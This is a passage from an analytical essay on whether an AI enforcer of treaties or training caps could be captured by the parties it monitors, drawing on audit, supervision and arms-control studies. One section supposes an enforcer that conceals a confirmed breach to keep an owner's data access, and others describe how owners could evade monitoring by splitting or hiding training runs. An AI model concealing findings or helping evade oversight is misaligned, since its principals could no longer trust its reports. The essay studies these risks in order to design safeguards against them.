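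Forethought has a version of this worry about its own proposal. If every nightwatchman were identical and had the same bug, every settled star system would be in danger at once, because each nightwatchman would be stronger than everyone around it. Using different designs would confine a bug to some of the star systems, but it would also raise the chance that at least one design is flawed. If each of ten independent designs had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, that chance would be 9.6 percent. Forethought fears that one rogue system could destroy everything within its reach, so a small failure may be as bad as a general one. An enforcer of a training cap would gain more from using different designs if the world could survive one missed training run.

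Identical copies are also easier to correct, which the argument tends to leave out. Once somebody finds an error, engineers can fix it in every copy and rerun old cases to see which ones it affected. A human agency would have to retrain its staff and could rarely re-examine so many files. Whether copying helps or hurts overall therefore depends on how soon somebody finds the errors that favour monitored parties, who have no reason to report them.

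### Learning a stable rule

Parties that face the same decision rule many times can work out what satisfies it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues do not think secrecy is a reliable defence, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the results.

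In Hardt and colleagues' model, a decision-maker publishes a rule, and the party being judged alters its evidence whenever doing so costs less than acceptance is worth. A good rule allows for this. If parents would buy up to 40 extra books to get a child into a school, and the school wants families with at least 100, it should ask for 140. Families with exactly 100 must then buy 40 books they don't need, so other people's gaming costs honest applicants money. The researchers found efficient ways to design such rules for some kinds of cost, but showed that in general even a close approximation to the best rule can be too hard to compute. And if altering the evidence costs almost nothing, raising the standard achieves little. An enforcer should therefore rely as much as possible on evidence that is hard or expensive to fake.

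Air pollution monitoring also illustrates the risk of being predictable. Many American monitors run only on certain days, and the EPA has published the schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study places monitored once every six days and found significantly worse air on the days in between. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the temporary improvement. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found that, at certain sites that operated every third day, fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on average when the monitors were off. But it was also about 4 percent higher when monitors that normally ran every day were off, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. The evaluation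 found no proof of malice at any particular site.

These monitors served a human agency, so human enforcers can be predictable too. An AI could choose inspection days at random more easily than an office that has to book flights and hotels. But human inspectors vary without anyone planning it, while the designers of an AI enforcer would have to build the variation in and defend it against parties who demanded to know how they would be judged.

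Such demands can be reasonable, and they can succeed. The US Federal Reserve runs a yearly stress test, which estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession and helps set how much capital they must hold. In 2025 it proposed to publish the models behind the test and invite comments on them. One of its governors, Miran, argued that openness would increase trust in the regulator and improve its rules (Miran, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). Another governor, Barr, expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and noted that nobody can take back a model once it is public (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). The Federal Reserve adopted the changes by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

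Barr also predicted that banks would object to the parts of the models that raised their capital requirements and ignore the parts that understated their risks, so each round of corrections would lower the requirements. Ordinary mistakes could lead to the capture of an AI enforcer in the same way. Its errors might at first be as likely to hurt data centre owners as to help them, but owners would appeal only against the errors that hurt them, and after some years most of the remaining errors would favour them. The principal could counter this by having somebody recheck a random sample of the sites the enforcer had cleared. Under a treaty, rival states would also have a motive to challenge each other's clearances, if they could see enough of the evidence.

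Changing the rule often is only a partial answer. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the outcome depends heavily on which side adapts faster. Parties fit their behaviour to a rule that stays in place for a long time, but if the rule changes faster than they do, they can plan for its reaction. For example, some ride-hailing drivers logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on. The paper finds that both sides can sometimes do better when the rule reacts quickly. But the risk for an enforcer is that it would be reacting to reports from the parties it was supposed to check.

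### Drifting baselines

An enforcer needs to know roughly what is normal at a site, and the easiest source is the site's own past reports. Suppose a data centre does 100 units of work every month, but the figure it reports falls by 1 percent a month. The enforcer raises an alarm if a report differs from its baseline by more than 3 percent, and each accepted report becomes the new baseline.

| Months since the first report | Actual work | Reported work | Gap from the latest baseline | Gap from the first report |
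|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 100 | 96.1 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 12 | 100 | 88.6 | 1% | 11.4% |
| 36 | 100 | 69.6 | 1% | 30.4% |
| 69 | 100 | 50.0 | 1% | 50.0% |

The alarm never sounds, even when the owner is reporting only half of the work. It would have sounded in the fourth month if the enforcer had kept the first report as its baseline. An ageing meter or a series of small, convenient decisions about what to count could have the same effect without anyone cheating.

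Barr saw a similar danger in one of the Federal Reserve's new models, which would rely on banks' own estimates of some kinds of income and expense. Banks would have a reason to make more optimistic estimates, and these would bias the model over time.

A fixed baseline also has problems. If the data centre's work really grew by 1 percent a month, a fixed baseline would trigger a false alarm in the third month, and new chips might trigger one immediately. The enforcer would eventually have to update the baseline, and the owner's latest figures might be all it had. It needs an occasional measurement that the owner does not control. In the example, one accurate measurement a year would keep the gap below about 11 percent. Similarly, the EPA's watchdog recommended regularly checking the official monitors against other pollution measurements, and the EPA agreed.

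Human agencies can drift in the same way, and staff turnover may make it harder for them to notice. An AI could keep every report and easily compare each new one with the oldest. It would be more exposed than a human agency only if it kept learning from the reports without a fixed point of reference. This could well happen, because part of the appeal of AI regulation is that it can adapt without waiting for officials to rewrite the rules. Cuéllar and Huq count this flexibility as a benefit but warn that a self-updating rule may drift because its designers specified the goal badly or somebody interfered with it.

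### Cooperation as a bargaining chip

An owner who can cut off an enforcer's data has leverage over it. Suppose designers train an enforcer to maximise a score, with one point for each month of complete data from a site and ten points for each confirmed breach. The enforcer finds a breach, but reporting it would lead the owner to withhold data for two years. Reporting would gain 10 points and lose 24, so the enforcer scores better by saying nothing. The owner does not have to make a threat if the enforcer can predict that the owner would withhold data.

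Any objective that rewards access for its own sake creates this incentive, including one based on the number of sites covered or the number of states that remain in a treaty. An objective that looks proper, such as finding as many breaches as possible over the long run, can also create it. An enforcer with that aim might overlook a small breach to keep access that it expected would reveal two larger ones. Its principal might approve, much as police sometimes leave a minor dealer alone to reach the supplier. But owners would then have a reason to make their continued cooperation seem as valuable as possible.

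The incentive disappears if the objective scores each finding only on whether it was correct given the evidence, whatever the owner does next. It also disappears if the enforcer loses nothing when the owner stops supplying data, for instance because the objective rewards it as much for reporting a refusal as for obtaining the data.

Human inspectors face the same pressure, since they cannot work in a state that expels them. But people have mixed motives, and an official who dislikes a quiet bargain may resign or talk to a journalist. An AI trained on a single score might follow it more consistently than any official would. But an AI, unlike an official, has an objective that its designers can choose, so the bargaining problem is the easiest of the four to solve in theory. In practice, training may not produce the intended objective. The principal may also want some leniency, because states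 that fear the collapse of a treaty may prefer an enforcer that overlooks minor breaches. Stricter software would not help in that case, since the leniency would be part of the mandate.

### What the position has to show

This position is right only if an AI would do worse than a human agency with the same access and powers. The most direct test would be to give the same files to copies of an AI and to working inspectors from a single agency, and to measure within each group how often an account that misleads one member also misleads the others. If the inspectors' errors were as closely correlated as the copies', the argument from shared errors would be much weaker.

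Proponents also have to show that the errors left after years of appeals would favour monitored parties, because errors in both directions are not capture. They also have to show that the weaknesses would survive ordinary precautions, such as random inspections, an independent check on the baseline and an objective that gives no credit for access. It is not enough that an AI enforcer without these precautions might be easy to capture, because a badly designed human agency is easy to capture too.

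All four arguments also assume that the monitored parties would still have evidence the enforcer could not get elsewhere. If a capable AI could find out for itself what happens inside a data centre, the owner would gain much less from learning the AI's rule, slanting its own reports or threatening to withhold data.

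## The case that capable AI would end the dependence

Regulators depend on industry largely because they are short of staff, time and specialists. OSHA, which took many of its standards from trade associations, started with about one employee for every 25,000 workers it had to protect. People who expect AI to end the dependence think a capable enforcer would not have these shortages. It could assign a thousand copies of itself to one data centre, read every log and invoice it received, and know as much about chips as the owner's engineers. It could compare the owner's account with customs records, electricity bills and satellite pictures within hours, and it would have no career to protect.

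Kara Stein, a member of the board that oversees American auditors, made a modest version of this case in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation 2.0*, an essay based on a 2023 lecture. Stein thought algorithms could be "great equalizers" for agencies with little money or expertise, provided they had enough good data. In one of Stein's examples, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) searched a database of trades and uncovered an alleged fraud by an employee who kept trading just ahead of the employer's large orders. They did not need the employee's cooperation to find the pattern. Stein conceded that agencies would never be able to afford technology as good as that of the most sophisticated firms. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes no such concession, because its enforcer would be by far the most capable AI in existence.

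### Which routes to capture would close

An AI that had no use for money or jobs could not be captured through bribes or job offers, the means of capture that economists modelled first. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain that a firm may prefer to offer regulators later jobs instead of bribes because the jobs are public, which shows that the firm is committed to rewarding leniency. An AI enforcer would remove this incentive, but the gain may be small because there is little evidence that hoping for a later job makes officials lenient.

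Other career worries may matter more. Agrell and Gautier cite a study by Clare Leaver of American utility commissions, in which regulators with shorter terms were less likely to review prices after a firm's costs had fallen. Leaver's explanation is that firms complain loudly about tough decisions, which is dangerous for an official soon up for reappointment. Agrell and Gautier also cite research by Makkai and Braithwaite that links leniency to workload, since every breach an inspector finds creates more work. An AI would have neither problem, but if its principal retrained it whenever data centre owners complained loudly enough, the complaints would shape its decisions too.

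The natural answer to information capture is an enforcer that can read everything it is sent. If a proposed rule drew 100,000 comments of five pages each, an official reading 200 pages every working day would need more than eleven years to finish all 500,000 pages. Enough copies of an AI model could read the comments in a day, check each claim against the rest of the file and draft the replies that courts expect.

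An AI could also check everything that a human auditor has to sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who can inspect 8 of a company's 20 data controls a year and spots 80 percent of the faults in those 8. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent, in one year, and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69 percent, over three. An AI that checked all 20 controls equally well would catch it 80 percent of the time in the first year. But if the company disclosed so little that each check had only a 30 percent chance of revealing a fault, the AI would catch it 30 percent of the time, slightly less than the 32 percent the human managed with fuller disclosure.

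Flooding might also take a new form, since an owner with its own AI could produce ten thousand explanations for an odd meter reading at almost no cost. The enforcer could read them all, but somebody would still have to examine the meter to find out whether it was faulty. The enforcer's reading also wouldn't bring back the public interest groups that drop out when a file becomes too technical. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* warns that such groups may run into a "computational wall" if agency staff and well-financed companies develop the analytical tools together.

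The same essay gives a good example of how expertise could replace information from industry. Machine-learning models can predict how toxic an untested chemical is from data on chemicals with related structures, so an agency doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer's study. An AI enforcer might similarly estimate the efficiency of a data centre's chips from other sites that use the same chips for similar work. This would be better than adopting the owner's 20 percent, as long as the figures from the other sites did not come from owners with the same interest in a low number.

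Comparing sources would help mainly against deception. If five unconnected parties each held a record with a 30 percent chance of exposing a false declaration, checking all five would expose it 83 percent of the time. A fixed objective would prevent firms from winning the regulator over, but Tai pointed out that they would then have less reason to volunteer useful studies.

### Analysis and access

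AI would reduce only part of the cost that drives soft capture. In Agrell and Gautier's model, a regulator pays m to carry out its own study and can avoid the expense by passing on the firm's report. Let m = a + c, where a is the cost of analysis, such as reading, calculating and writing up, and c is the cost of getting measurements that the owner has not volunteered. The second cost includes negotiations, delays and any cooperation the enforcer loses by insisting. Cheap AI drives a towards zero but does little to reduce c, much of which the owner controls.

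In the original model, the principal pays for any report, good or bad, so even a tiny m gives the regulator a reason to use the firm's report. Suppose instead that designers give the enforcer 100 points for each correct verdict, and can check enough verdicts for this to work. Suppose also that its verdicts would be right 80 percent of the time if it did its own study and 60 percent if it relied on the owner's report. The study then earns 20 extra points on average, so the enforcer does it only if a + c is below 20.

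| Situation | Analysis (a) | Access (c) | Total | Response to a 60 percent accurate report | Lowest accuracy the enforcer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency | 30 | 10 | 40 | Accepts it | 50% (a coin toss) |
| AI, cooperative owner | 1 | 10 | 11 | Does its own study | 69% |
| AI, obstructive owner | 1 | 25 | 26 | Accepts it | 54% |
| AI, evidence from outside the site | 1 | 0 | 1 | Does its own study | 79% |

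If the owner cooperates, cheap analysis removes the motive for soft capture. An owner who wants to head off a study must also now offer a report that is at least 69 percent accurate, which gives the principal better information. Obstruction undoes most of this, because once access costs 25, the enforcer accepts the owner's report even if analysis is free.

An enforcer that took no bribes would bring a separate saving. In the earlier numerical example, a low-cost firm gains 0.75 if the regulator uses the firm's report instead of its own, so the firm would pay up to that amount. Since half of firms have low costs, the expected bribe is 0.375. The principal can outbid the bribe by rewarding correct outcomes, but honest work makes a correct outcome only 20 percentage points more likely, so the reward has to be five times the bribe, or about 1.9. The better report is worth only 0.56 to the principal,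 who would therefore give up on honest studies if a human regulator could keep the whole bribe, whereas the reward for an AI would have to cover only the effort.

Even an enforcer with good reason to do its own study can learn only what its evidence supports. If the owner's meters and logs do not show how efficiently the chips ran, analyzing them further may not help. Suppose that an AI without access to the site could reach 65 percent accuracy at most. At a cost of 1 it would still do the study, because the result would be 5 points more accurate than the owner's report. This would remove the motive for soft capture, but the principal would be only slightly better off.

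### How automated supervision has performed

A report by ACUS (2024), a US federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, describes machine-learning tools the SEC uses to find suspicious filings, and an EPA experiment in choosing which facilities to inspect. It is less clear whether such tools improve compliance. Evidence from Brazilian banking is encouraging, but evidence from Senegalese tax collection is discouraging.

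Since the end of 2010, software at Brazil's central bank has continuously examined the reports that financial institutions must file. It compares each institution with its own past and with similar institutions, and looks for inconsistent figures, such as branch deposits that do not add up to the parent bank's total. Analysts pass any concern to supervisors, whose response can be anything from an email to a visit. In *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied 1,285 institutions, of which 204 received such attention at least once between 2010 and 2022. They compared changes at those 204 institutions over the following two years with changes at the others.

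After the intervention, the targeted institutions reported about 20 percent more bad loans and set aside about 20 percent more to cover losses. They also lowered their riskiest borrowers' credit ratings, closer to the ratings other banks gave the same borrowers, which suggests the targeted institutions had been understating the risk. Other banks in the same municipality changed their reporting too. The software did not choose its targets at random. They tended to be larger and less profitable than the rest, but the researchers found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the intervention.

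This is good evidence that better analysis can get more truth out of a monitored party's own figures, but weaker evidence about AI. The software's exact methods are confidential, people handled every case, and the effect was stronger when the supervisors were more experienced. Degryse and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion, as banks learned what the supervisor expected and how much it could find out. The banks also already had to file regular accounts and admit inspectors every one to three years, so the supervisor had much of the access it needed before the software ran.

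*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, and those audits detected 47 percent less evasion. Corruption did not fall. The researchers calculate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which they attribute to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and gaps in the data.

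The gaps remained even though some of the data came from third parties. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists customs records, treasury payments and third-party reports of firms' sales among the study's sources. Inspectors may have known things about local businesses that nobody had written down. They may also have put less effort into audits they had not chosen, which would make the algorithm look worse than it was. A current AI model is far more capable than a risk score, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best analysis would do, though no model can use local knowledge it never receives.

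An enforcer can fill some of those gaps by inspecting places it knows little about. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) models a regulator whose data come from its own monitoring. If the regulator considers only the immediate benefit of each inspection, its past data are worthless. If it also inspects to learn, it stays vigilant for longer and the monitored party commits fewer breaches. An AI might plan such inspections more patiently than an agency under pressure for quick results, if it has access to the places it needs to inspect.

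### Firms that change their methods

Monitored parties can also adapt after an enforcer catches them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies this with an inspection game, in which one side decides how to look for violations and the other decides whether to commit them. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm chooses whether to start a harmful practice. If the regulator detects the practice and imposes a penalty, which is capped, the firm can either stop or pay to redesign the practice so that the regulator has to detect it again.

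The game has three equilibria, which are stable patterns of behaviour. In "full compliance", the firm never starts the harmful practice. In "harm until recognition", it starts but stops once caught. In "persistent redesign", it returns with a new version of the practice each time it is caught.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how monitoring can increase without doing any good. Suppose a forbidden practice earns a firm 1 unit a month until the regulator detects it, the fine is 2 units, and redesigning the practice costs 3. Redesigning is then profitable if the new version goes undetected for more than five months on average.

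| Average months to detection | Profit from the first version | Profit from each redesigned version | What the firm does | Cases in the first year | Months of harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 7 | Redesigns every time | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Redesigns every time | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | Stops once caught | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the detection time from twelve months to six doubles the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm, because the firm replaces each version as soon as the regulator catches it. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. Faster detection helps only once it takes less than five months. If the firm then uses AI to cut the cost of a redesign from 3 to 1, the threshold falls to three months. A regulator that takes four months, which had been fast enough, would again face persistent redesign.

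Congestion is worse if people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose an AI examines 10,000 computing jobs a month, of which 10 are breaches. It flags 9 of the breaches and 1 percent of the innocent jobs, or about 109 jobs in total. Reviewers with time to check 50 would find about four breaches. If the AI flagged all 10 breaches and the same number of innocent jobs, they would still find fewer than five. If it instead flagged only 0.1 percent of the innocent jobs, there would be about 19 flags, and reviewers could check them all and find all 9 breaches. An enforcer that acted without human review would avoid the queue, but at the 1 percent rate it would accuse the owners of about a hundred innocent jobs a month.

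*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, which applies a similar framework to competition law, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a violation. For example, if a data centre owner split a forbidden training run into many small jobs, the enforcer could log every job without realising that together they broke the cap. An AI has an advantage in recognising violations, because once one copy has learned to spot a tactic like this, engineers can transfer what it learned to every other copy.

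The model therefore supports the optimists' claim that enough monitoring can end the cycle of evasion. But under a cap on training, the monitored parties would include the world's leading AI developers, who could probably redesign their methods more easily than anyone. In the model, the regulator can also choose its own detection technology, while an enforcer that relied on owners' records would have only part of that choice. A regulator that falls behind is not captured, since it may still judge every case fairly, but an overloaded regulator has more reason to accept a convenient report from the owner.

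### Which breaches are easy to see

The night-watchman post gives no evidence for its prediction that invasions would be easy to observe and bioterrorism only a little harder. Whether the prediction is right depends on how much of a breach is visible from outside and how different it looks from lawful activity.

Invasion is a case that supports the post's optimism. It takes a large force and long preparation, satellites can watch it without anyone's permission, and little besides a military exercise looks like it. Intentions are harder to see. In early 2022, satellite pictures showed Russian forces massing near Ukraine, but many observers still doubted that Russia would attack. An enforcer strong enough to stop an army at the border would not need to know the army's intentions in advance.

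Bioterrorism may need only a few people, a room and equipment that many lawful laboratories own, so satellites would be of little use. An AI would help most by comparing records, because a small group has to buy its materials from suppliers who usually have no reason to hide the sale. If suppliers had to report their sales, the post's guess would be reasonable for small groups, but it is less convincing for a state that runs its own laboratories and makes its own supplies. The standard of success is also very high, since an enforcer that stopped nine engineered pandemics out of ten would not have made bioterrorism manageable. Forethought would similarly tolerate surveillance that missed some tax evasion, but not surveillance that missed an attempt to destroy the universe.

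The optimistic case is weakest for training runs. A large data centre is easy to find, but a forbidden run inside it can look much like permitted work. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says that telling benign from dangerous AI is a particular difficulty in verifying a treaty. Forethought raises a similar problem for someone who makes a deal for a distant galaxy to run certain simulated minds. That person could probably not tell from space whether the galaxy's computers were running those minds or something else.

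A dominant night watchman could solve this with its own instruments, but the post also considers weaker versions, in case the great powers cannot agree on a dominant one. The United States and China might each build a night watchman to oversee the other's side, or states might refuse to give the enforcer the means to use force, leaving it to rely on diplomacy. These enforcers could analyse evidence as well as the dominant one, but what they saw inside a data centre would depend on what its owner was required to show them.

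## The case that the rules for collecting evidence decide the outcome

The first two positions concern whether an AI would be easier or harder to mislead than an official. People who take the third position ask instead who chooses, pays for and checks the enforcer's sources. They expect enforcement by either officials or an AI to drift in the monitored party's favour if that party does all three, and to work reasonably well if somebody else does. A dominant night watchman would be an exception, because it could write its own rules for collecting evidence.

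The best evidence for this position comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where some auditors worked under two sets of rules at once.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

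*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

Working with the board, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to new rules for two years.

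| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which remeasure a random 20 percent without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 40,000 or 35,000 for the rest |

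Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that airborne particles were within the legal limit at 93 percent of these plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73 percent. The colleges found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5 percent under the new rules, a reduction of roughly 80 percent.

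The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the difference as 28 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. A plant at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or lost its electricity in over 70 percent of cases, while a plant slightly over the limit rarely did. Better evidence therefore changed behaviour only where the board was likely to act on it. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because capping the most extreme readings shrinks it by a third or more.

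For the third position, the most telling result concerns the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules. Honest firms had not simply volunteered for the new scheme, since these firms changed what they reported according to who had hired them. (A comparison of the same firms against the colleges' measurements points the same way, but there were fewer readings and the result is less certain.)

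The sample was too small to test the changes separately, so the researchers tested them as a package, and nobody can say how much each one contributed. The readings that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else might have changed at the same time. The researchers also think that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and go on inventing readings. If auditors are checked but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

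An AI would not invent readings to save on laboratory fees, but the Gujarat problem would return if data centre owners could choose among several certified AI auditors and paid the companies that made them. Owners would tend to pick the most lenient auditor, and the companies would soon learn which features sold. This would happen even if the AI had no motives of its own.

The experiment is limited as evidence about an AI enforcer in two ways. First, Gujarat's auditors could measure the smoke and waste water themselves, and so could the colleges that checked them. The reforms gave auditors a reason to use access they already had, so the results don't show what would happen if the checkers also had to rely on the owner's instruments. Second, the abuse was mostly fabrication, which is closer to deception for pay than to gradually adopting an industry's assumptions.

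In the Senegalese tax experiment, the audits that the algorithm chose detected much less evasion than those the inspectors chose, although the legal powers were the same. This suggests that the choice of enforcer also matters. The claim that the rules for collecting evidence matter most is therefore more plausible than the claim that nothing else matters.

### Rival inspectors and common inspectors

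Arms control treaties differ in who checks compliance. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study from an online research sprint hosted by Uppsala University, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several parties, the parties inspected each other in 53 percent of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26 percent, and an existing outside body did it in 21 percent.

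A rival has little reason to be lenient. If American inspectors missed a forbidden training run in China, the United States would bear the consequences. If China shut the inspectors out, the United States could do the same to China's. A rival is more likely to be too suspicious than too lenient, so capture is a small risk. The larger risks are that nobody else believes its accusations, or that both sides want to exceed the cap and quietly agree not to complain.

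A common inspector might report both sides in that case, but it has weaknesses a rival lacks. It depends on all the parties for access and money, and it can't retaliate by closing its own data centres to inspection, because it has none. If one state stops cooperating, as Iran has at times with the IAEA, the inspector can only tell the other states, and they may not want a confrontation. Each of them also has a reason to prefer an inspector that is not too demanding, since the same inspector will inspect them too.

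Chennery and colleagues also found that common bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, the most hostile kind, which follow a suspicion of cheating, although they ran only 21 percent of all mechanisms. The researchers conclude that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. A simpler explanation may be that an accused state would rather admit a neutral inspector than its accuser. The counts show what negotiators agreed to, but not which arrangement caught more cheating.

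A single AI enforcer would be a common inspector. In one version of the night-watchman proposal, the United States and China each build an AI to oversee the other's side, which is closer to rival inspection. A treaty could also combine the two, with rivals gathering evidence against each other and a common enforcer judging it. The enforcer would then have a second supplier of information about every site, with the opposite bias.

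### Making honest reports pay

A regulator can also leave information in the monitored party's hands but change what that party gains by revealing it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test a company's AI service from outside but cannot see how the company built it. The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers a menu of licences, each of which ties what the company may earn to how its service does in testing. The regulator aims to design the menu so that every company that meets the standard can find a profitable licence and no company that falls short can.

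Suppose a service must pass more than 90 percent of a large set of tests. A company pays a $9 million entry fee for a licence, which allows it to earn $10 million if its service passes one test drawn at random and nothing if it fails. A company that passes 95 percent of the tests expects to earn $9.5 million, so it enters. One that passes 80 percent expects $8 million and stays away. The regulator doesn't have to ask either company how good its service is, because each company acts on what it already knows. A single test is a poor guide to quality, so some good companies will fail it and lose money, but expected earnings still give good companies a reason to enter and bad ones a reason to stay away.

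Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if every random mixture of rule-breaking services also breaks the rule, and the set of rule-breaking services includes its own borderline cases. Checklists often fail the first condition. Suppose a service must now pass more than 90 percent of the tests on each of two tasks. One model passes 100 percent on the first task and 85 percent on the second, and another does the reverse. Both models break the rule, but a company that sends each query to one of the two at random passes 92.5 percent on each task and complies. Its expected earnings under any licence are the average of what the two models would earn separately, so a licence that loses money for both models also loses money for the mixture. The regulator therefore has to let in a model that breaks the rule or turn away a service that meets it.

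A cap on training raises a different difficulty, because a single run can breach it. If an owner hides one forbidden run among 10,000 permitted jobs and the enforcer examines 100 jobs at random, the enforcer has a 1 percent chance of picking that run. The owner can lose at most its entry fee, which may be trivial compared with the value of the forbidden model. Such menus suit companies that want to make money in a regulated market, but they are unlikely to deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage.

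Reporting duties are a more familiar tool, but they can work poorly if reporting is costly. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that each see part of a money-laundering network. The banks would all gain from pooling what they know. But a bank that flags a customer may face an expensive investigation and lose business, while the other banks share the benefit, so each bank is tempted to understate the risks it sees. Owners of data centres would face a similar choice if they had to report customers who seemed to be splitting a forbidden training run among several sites.

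In the paper's simulations, banks that shared nothing achieved 54 percent of the best possible result for society. A duty to share everything raised this only to 56 percent, while well-designed rewards raised it to 87 percent. The "backfiring" in the title refers to a stronger claim, that sharing can be worse than not sharing. The abstract makes this claim about mandates, but the introduction makes it about voluntary sharing without rewards. If competition is fierce enough, banks slant the reports they pool so much that each would do better with its own honest data. The simulations used artificial transactions, so the percentages illustrate the argument and do not measure the effect of any real mandate.

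The rewards use a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that honesty earns the highest expected score. One simple rule gives 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability of a crime and y is 1 if a crime comes to light and 0 if not. A bank that believes the risk is 30 percent expects a score of 0.79 if it says so and 0.75 if it reports 10 percent. If the low report also saves the bank more than that 0.04 difference in investigation costs, it will still lie, so Ni and colleagues tie those costs to the banks' combined reports instead of to any one bank's. In a large group, a bank's own report then has almost no effect on what it must pay.

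The scheme depends on the truth coming out eventually. If investigators confirmed only half of all crimes and the rest counted as innocent transactions, the bank would do best by reporting 15 percent, which is half the real risk. That would be an honest forecast of what investigators would find. An AI enforcer that scored owners' declarations in this way would need an independent way to find out which ones were false.

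### Distance from the regulated

To curb information capture, Wagner proposes changes to how agencies receive information, some of which would restore the missing opposition. Courts would look harder at a rule if one side had dominated the process of writing it, and would defer to the agency if all sides had taken part. The government could appoint advocates for interests that would otherwise be absent, pay public interest groups to take part in obscure technical cases, or offer prizes for the most useful comments.

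Other reforms would limit the flow of information by having agencies set page limits and log every private contact with the parties. A trade association told Coglianese that its comments on one set of EPA proposals filled about a foot and a half of shelf, but that it cut its case to 100 pages when it went to court. It admitted that on many of the points it dropped, "we were just whining". An AI enforcer could read all of the comments, so it would need page limits less. A contact log would still help the principal check whether the enforcer's estimates had changed after it heard from one side.

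Two of the proposals fit an AI enforcer particularly well. In one, which Wagner calls "policy in the raw", a small team drafts a first version of a rule before hearing from any interested party, and the agency must later explain any important departure from it. If the enforcer in the earlier example had been required to publish its own estimate of chip efficiency first, anybody could have seen how far the owners moved it towards their 20 percent. Officials cannot forget what they have heard, but an AI could produce the raw version even after the owners have made their submissions, because engineers can give the same question to a fresh copy that has not seen them.

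The other proposal sets companies against each other. A manufacturer with a cleaner product could petition the EPA to regulate a dirtier competitor more strictly, and the two would dispute the facts before the agency. Similarly, an owner whose chips ran at 40 percent efficiency might challenge a rival's claim of 20 percent. This only works if some companies gain from strict enforcement, because owners who all benefit from the low figure have no reason to dispute it.

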